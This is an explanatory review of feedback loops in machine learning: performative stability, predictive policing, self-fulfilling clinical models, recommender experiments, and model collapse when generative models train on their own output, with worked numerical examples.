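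This is true even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. In this case, the difficulty depends on the parameters being limited, for example to values between 0 and 1. Without limits, the developer could easily solve the problem as a system of linear equations. The result describes the worst case with many parameters, so a typical loop with a high gain may still be tractable.

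Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by deploying a mixture of models and choosing one at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

The school can find such a mixture by fitting each forecast to all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the next forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach 0.5. As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies to all the past choices taken together, not to the latest one.

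The general proof uses regret, which after T rounds is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. Many standard learning methods guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also holds when the data changes in response to the model. If the developer then picks one of the T models at random, with equal probability, the average advantage of switching to any single model is at most the regret divided by T. In the school example, this advantage is 0.24 after 8 rounds and 0.025 after 100.

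The result holds however the data respond to the model, even if they change suddenly. But it guarantees only stability, and a stable mixture can still have a high loss. Because models are chosen at random, two identical applicants may also get different predictions, which a bank or school might find hard to justify.

### Fewer deployments

Another drawback of this method is that it requires many deployments. For a general convex loss, the guaranteed bound on the gap from stability shrinks as 1/√T after T deployments, so halving it takes four times as many. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year, according to Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

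The new method uses each deployment to rule out a large part of the remaining parameter space. The average gradient on the new data shows which side of the deployed model to discard. When the remaining region is small enough, the method calculates how often to use each of the models tried. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to d log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the allowed gap from stability. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of deployments instead of quadrupling the total. When a is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

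If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model that uses the average of the mixture's parameters, because that model is also stable. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever. In the earlier traffic example, a forecast of 30 minutes, the average of the two alternating forecasts, is stable.

### What retraining selects for

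A developer may also want to know whether the stable model reflects anything beyond its own influence. Hardt studies this by splitting each outcome into a part the model affects and a part it doesn't, and he calls the second part the stable signal. In the watch-time example, the stable signal is the 6 minutes people would watch on the clip's merits.

If the feedback is equally strong for every clip, retraining with a large enough penalty multiplies every clip's merit by the same number, so the ranking follows merit even if the site's influence is much stronger. In the earlier example, the worse clip ranked higher only because the two clips had different gains.

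Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Suppose each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of watching, the penalty is 0.5 and the site starts with a prediction of 0. The next two predictions are 4 and 7.2, so the changes are 4 and 3.2. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1 + 0.5 gives the feedback strength of 1.2. The merit is then 1.5 × (7.2 − 0.8 × 4) = 6 minutes. The site can calculate both before the loop settles.

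The calculation requires that neither the merit nor the feedback changes between rounds, so the estimate will be wrong if a clip goes out of fashion. The stable signal may also be undesirable. In lending, for example, it could include the effects of past discrimination on people's ability to repay.

### Errors that pass from round to round

In practice, developers train on limited samples, so each new model contains some random error. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides this error into two parts. The first comes from the latest sample, and the second comes from earlier rounds, because an error in the previous model also changed the data it produced. A standard confidence interval accounts for only the first part.

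If the gain is g and each sample adds an error with variance s², the total variance approaches s²/(1 − g²). At a gain of 0.2, this is only 4% more than s², and if the errors are normally distributed, a standard 95% interval contains the stable value about 94.5% of the time. At a gain of 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times s², and the interval contains the stable value only about 61% of the time.

Gao, Wen and colleagues correct for this by estimating how the data respond to small changes in the deployed model. They tested their method on artificial data, a partly simulated programme to help students, and a system that chooses which language model should answer a request. In all three, standard intervals could miss the stable value far more often than they should, even though they contained the best fit to the current data at close to the intended rate. Further retraining did not fix this.

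### Where the theory is hard to apply

The bank usually doesn't know its distribution map and may not be able to learn it from ordinary records. Suppose its model always predicts a high risk for people with low incomes. If many of them default, the bank can't tell how much of the default rate is due to their incomes and how much to the high interest rates it charged because of the prediction.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, suggest training a second model that takes both a person's features and the original prediction as inputs. They show that this can work in three situations:

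- The original predictions include some randomness, so similar people get different predictions.
- The predictions fall into a few categories, so people with nearly equal incomes can end up on either side of a boundary.
- The original model is much more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes, which helps to separate the two effects.

In each case, the bank must have recorded its predictions as well as applicants' features and outcomes. The method also assumes that predictions change only the outcomes, so it doesn't cover strategic classification, where people change their features.

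A second difficulty is that the basic theory assumes a model will produce the same data whenever it is deployed, regardless of what was deployed before. But a person who has paid high interest for five years may be in a worse position than a new borrower, even if the bank now treats them alike. If a navigation app gives poor forecasts, drivers may stop trusting it, so its later forecasts have less effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which retraining still converges if the environment does not respond too strongly. Farina and Perdomo also extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on every model deployed so far.

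The loss of a large neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so neither the convergence theorem nor the general guarantees for mixtures apply. Farina and Perdomo prove that with some non-convex losses, every mixture is at least 0.25 away from being stable. Suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1, the data point z always moves to θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when θ is far from z. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data, but moving to the farther end of the range would reduce the loss on those data by at least 0.25.

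The method that needs few deployments would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters, even with a convex loss, because the number of deployments it needs grows with the number of parameters. Hardt's analysis avoids part of this problem by working with predictions instead of parameters. But it assumes that each round finds the best possible predictions, which training a neural network on a finite sample doesn't guarantee.

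## How far do prediction and recommendation systems in use change their own data?

Only evidence from systems in use can show how strongly a model changes their data. A full feedback loop has four steps: a model makes a prediction, someone acts on it, the action changes what happens or what gets recorded, and developers train the next model on the new records. Most studies observe one or two of these steps and assume the rest.

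In a simulation, researchers write the rules for how people respond, so the results are only as reliable as those rules. Past records show what real people did, but not what they would have done without the system. In a field experiment, researchers assign the system at random to some people, places or days, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to it. Field experiments give the strongest evidence, but they usually end within months, before a slow loop would have much effect.

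### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the resulting loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district, leaving the other unpatrolled. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

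Suppose the two districts have equal crime, the officer finds one crime on every visit, and each district starts with one record. The first days might go like this:

| Day | Records in A | Records in B | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | B |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 71% | – |

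District A leads only because of luck, but the split doesn't tend to return to 50:50, because on average tomorrow's share of records equals today's. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, so the share settles. From this starting point, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. A longer starting record reduces the effect of luck but preserves any imbalance it contains. If past policing left 60 records in A and 40 in B, the final split will average 60:40, even though the districts have equal crime.

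When crime rates differ, the urn model exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols. This can take a very long time, because B's records grow roughly as A's to the power 1.1. If both start with one record and grow at their expected rates, B reaches 90% of patrols only after A has collected about 3.5 billion records. Software that discards old records can concentrate patrols in one area much sooner, because each new record carries more weight.

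Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, removing each ball with a 1% chance per round. In one pair of districts, estimates of drug use put 56.7% of the crime in one district, but in the model every patrol eventually went there. Crimes that residents report reduce the problem because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the higher-crime district about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points more than its share of crime. But their simulation of PredPol, a widely used commercial program, seemed prone to runaway feedback even when residents reported many crimes.

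The proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If patrols go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. If the districts have equal crime, they then contribute equal numbers of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the true ratio, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

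This work started from real records, but the researchers made assumptions about how much crime officers would find and assumed that patrols would not deter any. They also assumed that residents report crime equally well everywhere, and they warn that the correction may fail where this is false.

### What is known about policing systems in use

Feedback loops can skew police patrols towards different groups in different cities, so a result from one city is a poor guide to another. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster,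 so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the loop sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, whereas earlier simulations of Oakland had sent them to minority neighbourhoods.

The best-known field experiment took place in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Officers in three police divisions received maps made by an algorithm on randomly chosen days and by a human analyst on the other days. Each map marked 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, for officers to patrol when they had time. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. Crime was also higher in the algorithm's boxes, and the number of arrests per crime did not rise in any division. The shares of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between the algorithm's maps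 and the analysts'.

This experiment measured how forecasts affected arrests, but not whether arrests affected later forecasts. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the extra arrests didn't enter its data. Both kinds of day also shared the same divisions and the same accumulating records, so comparing them couldn't reveal a bias that built up slowly. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after the algorithm has been in use for a long time. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted about software trained on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue.

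Patrols can also reduce the crime that prompted them. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used features of one large jurisdiction's policy to separate the effect of patrols from the effect of existing crime. Sending police to the algorithm's boxes reduced serious property and violent crime, but it also had unequal racial effects on arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents. These findings suggest two opposing loops. Deterrence lowers the number of crimes reported in a box, which should send later patrols elsewhere, while traffic arrests add records that could bring patrols back. Which loop is stronger depends on which records the software uses.

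Police can concentrate in some neighbourhoods without prediction software. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers controlled for crime-driven demand and other factors. The records available for training therefore come from uneven observation, but the study does not show that an algorithm caused the unevenness.

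Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, standalone products have become much less common since then, and vendors now include prediction in wider surveillance packages. It also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found that only six met its strongest standard of evidence. The simulations show that a runaway loop is possible. The field studies confirm that forecasts change where police go and whom they arrest, but none of them followed a system through several rounds of retraining on records it had changed.

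### Why a pneumonia model rated asthma as protective

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, but only because doctors treated patients with asthma as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care, which more than made up for the added danger from asthma.

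Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma routinely get intensive care, and 5% of them die, though 20% would die without it. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for the asthma patients. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can safely go home, these patients lose the care that made the prediction true, and their death rate rises to 20%.

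The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their models consisted of readable rules. They chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Treatment had therefore affected the records, but the harm from deployment remained hypothetical.

In this example, a hospital that went ahead could at least discover its mistake, because four times as many asthma patients would die as the model predicted. In other cases, a harmful model can appear to improve.

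### How a model can stay accurate while harming patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict who will live another six months, using how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people it helped most.

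Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under the policy, 20 more patients die, but the AUC rises because the patients who were predicted to do badly now do even worse.

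An accuracy check misses the harm because it compares predictions with outcomes under the new policy. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare those outcomes with what would have happened under the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall after deployment if a treatment helps everyone at least a little and doctors give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome. Their proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

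The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors use the model to give a preventive drug to the high-risk group. If the drug halves their risk, it prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model because of this fall.

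Checking calibration gives more information. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived after deployment, so this check would detect a change. It wouldn't show whether the change was good, because the heart-attack model also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after deployment has either changed no treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

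Retraining would remove this warning. A new radiotherapy model would predict 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would keep refusing to treat them. The prediction would then keep coming true, making the model performatively stable.

This evidence comes from proofs and numerical experiments, not from hospital outcomes. It shows that monitoring accuracy is not enough, but it does not show how often hospitals use models of this kind. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

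### Recommenders that narrow choice in simulations

A recommender trains on clicks that depend partly on what it showed. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users who chose items partly by taste and partly by how prominently a recommender displayed them. The recommender retrained on these choices and counted the effect of its own display as popularity. Users' choices became more similar than their tastes justified, and the users did not benefit from the change.

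In that simulation, users' tastes stayed the same. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind modeled users whose interest in an item can rise or fall after the recommender shows it. In their model, small differences in interest could grow without limit. A recommender that knew users' interests perfectly sped up this growth because it kept showing them what they already liked. Showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed it.

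As with the simulation of user tampering, whether real people respond this strongly is a question for field studies.

### Do recommenders shape users, or do users choose?

The case for strong influence rests partly on experiments with X, formerly Twitter. In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. They also began to follow more accounts of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people continued to follow accounts they had found through it.

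Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days before the 2024 American election. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that ranking can change attitudes, though the researchers, not X, chose what to promote.

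Other evidence suggests that users' own choices matter more than recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts on YouTube the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched the videos the person had gone on to choose, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material on average, and the difference was largest for people who had watched a lot of partisan material. These people had apparently sought out more partisan videos than YouTube would have shown them.

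Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also found little effect on attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political polarization did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

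The X result makes these null findings harder to interpret. If an algorithm's influence persists in the accounts people follow, removing the algorithm for three months won't undo the effects of years of earlier use. Automated accounts can show how a recommender responds to a viewing history, but not whether it changes opinions, because they have none. The viewing histories may also reflect earlier recommendations, so a person's "own" choices are not fully independent of the system.

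The X experiment also found no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between parties, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that feeds determine people's politics. The best-supported view is that recommenders have large effects on what people see and how long they stay, but small or undetectable effects on most political attitudes over a few months. The change in whom people follow matters most for the feedback loop, because those accounts become part of the data that later rankings use. None of these experiments measured how much the changed data altered a retrained recommender.

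### How an operator can detect a loop

An operator can learn more than outside researchers because it controls the decisions and keeps the records. It can make a small share of decisions at random. For example, a bank could approve a random 1% of the applicants its model would reject. If they repay more often than the model predicts, the bank has found an error that its ordinary records would not reveal. With 10,000 rejected applicants, the bank would make 100 extra loans. If 30 of these borrowers default and each default costs $5,000, the test costs $150,000, less the interest from the other loans. In medicine and policing, the harm from a wrong decision falls on people other than the operator, so random decisions are acceptable only where it is uncertain which option is better.

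Another method is to keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group on which the model is never used. A video site might show 2% of its users a simple list of new videos for a year. It could then train one model on the holdout's data and another on everyone else's, and compare the two models' predictions for the same users. A difference larger than chance would produce would show how far the recommender had changed its data. The holdout group loses any benefit from the recommender, and the operator must keep the group separate for as long as the loop takes to develop. The comparison can understate the effect, because people may design their videos so that the recommender will promote them, and holdout users see those videos too.

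The operator can also correct its existing logs with inverse propensity weighting. This method divides each recorded outcome by the probability of the decision that produced it, so that outcomes of rare decisions count for more. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for police records that applies the same principle but discards records instead of weighting them.

Suppose a site has 500 documentary fans and 500 other users. It shows a new documentary to each fan with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.2.

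| Users | Number shown the film | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fans | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| 500 others | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | 300 |

The raw click rate of 42% (210 out of 500) is too high an estimate for the whole audience, because the site mostly showed the film to people who were likely to click. After reweighting, the estimate is 300 clicks from 1,000 users, or 30%, if the site showed the film to everyone.

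Reweighting requires no new experiment if the site already makes some decisions at random and records their probabilities, but the estimates can be very noisy. If the site showed the film to other users with a probability of 0.01, about five of them would see it, and each click would count as 100. A single click would raise the estimate for the whole audience from 25% to 35%. If the probability were zero, reweighting could not estimate how often these users would click.

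Reweighting also corrects only for which decisions the site made, not for how earlier decisions changed people. If months of recommendations turned some users into documentary fans, reweighting would accurately estimate their present tastes but wouldn't show that the site had helped create those tastes. To detect that influence, the site would need a holdout group set up before the recommendations began.

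## What happens when generative models are trained on model output?

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new examples from it. Later models may train on these examples, because developers collect them from the web or generate them on purpose when they run short of human text. If every model learned its distribution perfectly, this loop would change nothing. But models learn from finite samples, so each generation adds its own errors to those it inherits.

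### How a distribution loses its rare parts

Suppose a simple language model only counts how often each token appears, and each new model trains on 1,000 tokens generated by the previous one. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should appear once on average, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. The chance that the token has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A neural network gives even unseen tokens some probability, so it could in principle recover a lost token, but it rarely would.

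A bell curve also narrows over generations. Suppose each model fits a normal distribution (a Gaussian) to 100 samples from the previous model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. This underestimates the variance by 1% on average, because the samples cluster more tightly around the fitted mean than around the true mean. After 100 generations, the average variance is 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

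Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove a similar formula for tokens. Let D be the chance that two tokens drawn at random differ. If each generation trains only on n tokens from the last, the expected value of D after m generations is

D_m = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ D₀

In the end only one token remains, and each token's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability.

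Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average error in the estimated variance, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show how both can be true in a simpler case where the mean is known. The variance grows enormously in a few runs and approaches zero in nearly all the others, so its average across runs stays the same.

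The bell curve shrinks more slowly when the samples are larger. With a million samples per generation, it would take about a million generations to shrink as much as it does in 100 generations with 100 samples. These calculations therefore explain the mechanism but don't show that large models will collapse soon.

### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output no longer resembles the original data and often has little variety. Besides the error from finite samples, they describe errors that may arise because a model is too simple for its data or because its training method fits the data imperfectly.

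They tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the perplexity from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

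When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. The second test also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. Later models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced.

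The collapse was probably faster because the models generated their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours common phrases in every generation of models, which adds to the loss of rare phrases by chance.

### Keeping the old data

In the main test, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that text on the web accumulates instead. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

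With replacement, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, while with accumulation they stayed as good or improved slightly. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, sped up the decline under replacement.

Linear regression shows why the two methods differ. Each round fits a line to data, generates new outcomes from the line and adds fresh noise. If the first model has a squared error of C, replacement gives an error of nC after n rounds, because each round adds as much error as the first. With accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

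C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ C × π²/6

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64C, however many rounds follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding all the old data in round i and generating i batches from the latest model. This gives each model as much data as accumulation would, but none of it is the original data.

| Round | Replace | Replace with more data | Accumulate |
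|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The values in the middle column grow slowly but without limit. The language models behaved similarly, so the benefit of accumulation doesn't come only from having more data.

The evidence from other models is less clear. A model that generated faces still slowly got worse when data accumulated, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. The "real" data in the language experiment were already synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories.

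### Does accumulation only delay the harm?

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Suppose the true average height in a population is 170 cm, but a generator produces heights that average 165 cm. If 1% of the data come from the generator, the estimated average approaches 169.95 cm. More data reduce the random error but not the remaining 0.05 cm error.

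This is compatible with the result on accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the generator's quality fixed while the dataset grows, whereas in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, larger batches also improve the generators, because each one is trained on more data. Which result applies in practice depends on whether the synthetic text online comes mostly from models that keep improving or includes persistent mistakes.

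Another objection is that accumulation only slows the harm. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The first models produced new images, but later ones increasingly copied their training images. This also happened when the researchers kept all the old images and trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection. The share of originals in each sample shrinks as the collection grows, falling to one in eleven after ten generated batches the size of the original set.

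Training on model output can make a model worse even when its error stays bounded. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, point out that all the synthetic data in these loops come from one batch of real data, so they can't contain more information about the world than that batch. The paper cites a finding that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. In the regression example, the error is eventually 64% higher.

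Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as collapse.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Does accumulation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in the regression |
| Error stays above some fixed level, however much real data the loop starts with | Yes, in the regression |
| Rare details disappear | Only partly, in the face images |
| The model copies instead of creating | No, in Shi and colleagues' tests on fixed-size samples |
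| The model is worse than one trained only on the real data | No, in the regression |

The first definition comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and the second from He and colleagues. Simple accumulation describes the web better than replacement does, since developers have no reason to throw away all their old human text, but it isn't an exact description because people also keep writing.

### How much fresh data does a loop need?

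He and colleagues studied a loop in which new real data arrive every round but the old real data are no longer available, for example because privacy law requires a company to delete them. The latest model's output can then help, because it preserves some information from the deleted data.

Suppose a model estimates an average from equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data. Let w be the weight on the real data and V the long-run error, measured in units of the error from one real batch. The synthetic batch has the previous model's error plus its own sampling error, so

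V = w² + (1 − w)²(V + 1)

Using only real data (w = 1) gives an error of 1, and equal weights give 0.667. The best weight on real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the error at that weight is also about 0.618. To use this weight, a developer must be able to tell real and synthetic data apart.

Xu and colleagues find that, without new real data, the number of synthetic samples per round must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to limit the error. For estimating an average, doubling the sample each round keeps the final error at twice that of the first model. A biased method needs even faster growth.

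*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) takes a different theoretical approach, studying only whether a model can learn to produce valid new sentences. An adversary shows a generator examples from an unknown language but may mix in the generator's own earlier outputs, including its mistakes. This does no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration. If the number may differ between languages, in some cases the generator would succeed on clean data but fails when its own outputs are mixed in. These are worst-case results and do not show how fast real models deteriorate.

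### Text can get worse while looking more sophisticated

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) measured which features of language disappear. Five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters each trained on 3,000 of their own texts per generation, with no human text added. By the end, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than twice as often and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often. Question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%. The average sentence became more complex by standard measures, so a developer who watched only those measures might think the writing had improved.

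Liu argues that a feature's grammatical depth predicts its decline better than its frequency does. Across all five models, the correlation with decline was 0.54 for depth and 0.225 for frequency, and depth had no such effect when a model trained on human text. But the pattern was not statistically significant for GPT-2 alone, and exclamation marks fell by 99% even though Liu classed them as shallow. Self-training changed some kinds of language much more than others, but it is less certain that depth explains why.

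### How much new text is machine-written?

*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, estimated that about half of new English-language articles on the web were mainly machine-written. Graphite ran a commercial detector on 65,000 articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o.

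If a detector with these error rates flags 50% of articles, the true share is about 48%:

(0.50 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006) ≈ 0.48

But writers use many models and often edit the results. If the detector actually missed 20% of machine-written articles, the true share would be about 60%.

Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated depend heavily on the definition. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, checked 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI-generated text on 74% of them, but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-generated. Neither figure measures the share in a training set, because training sets also include older text, books and code, and developers remove low-quality pages from them. If people wrote the older three-quarters of a collection and half of the newest quarter, 12.5% of the whole collection would be machine-written.

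### Selection turns the loop into optimization

The basic theory of collapse assumes that later models train on unselected output, but people usually post the images they like and discard the others. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of bright and muted pictures, and users post 60% of the bright ones and 40% of the muted ones. If the next model trains only on the posted pictures, 60% of its output will be bright. Each round multiplies the ratio of bright to muted by 1.5, so after ten rounds about 98% of pictures would be bright, even with unlimited samples.

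In 2024, Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved that retraining on curated output in this way maximizes the preferences of the people who choose. The loop therefore acts like reinforcement learning from human feedback, although nobody has trained a reward model. Mixing in real data limits the effect. If half of each training set were unselected real pictures, split equally between bright and muted, the share of bright pictures would settle at about 59%.

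A verifier can improve a model in the same way. If a developer trains the next model only on programs that pass their tests, that model learns from working code even if most of the first model's programs failed. But the loop optimizes only what the tests measure, so the programs can become repetitive or hard to read, much as valid problems became repetitive in language-model self-play.

A developer can also select for variety. Shi and colleagues chose training images that differed from one another, which slowed the model's shift from creating new images to copying its training images and improved image quality. This counteracts the loss of variety but doesn't remove errors, since a badly distorted image may also differ from the others.

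### When repeated use amplifies bias

Collapse reduces variety, but a loop can also strengthen a particular bias. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs in which nobody can tell whether a woman is a nurse or a doctor. If 67% of the existing labels are "nurse", a classifier that always picks the more likely answer will label every new photo "nurse". Once users add as many of these photos as the dataset already contains, the share of "nurse" labels rises to 83%. A model that chose "nurse" 67% of the time would be wrong more often but leave the share unchanged.

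Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this growth. Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the model labels k, and that a model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. If b is the excess bias in the data once the loop settles, then

b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ)

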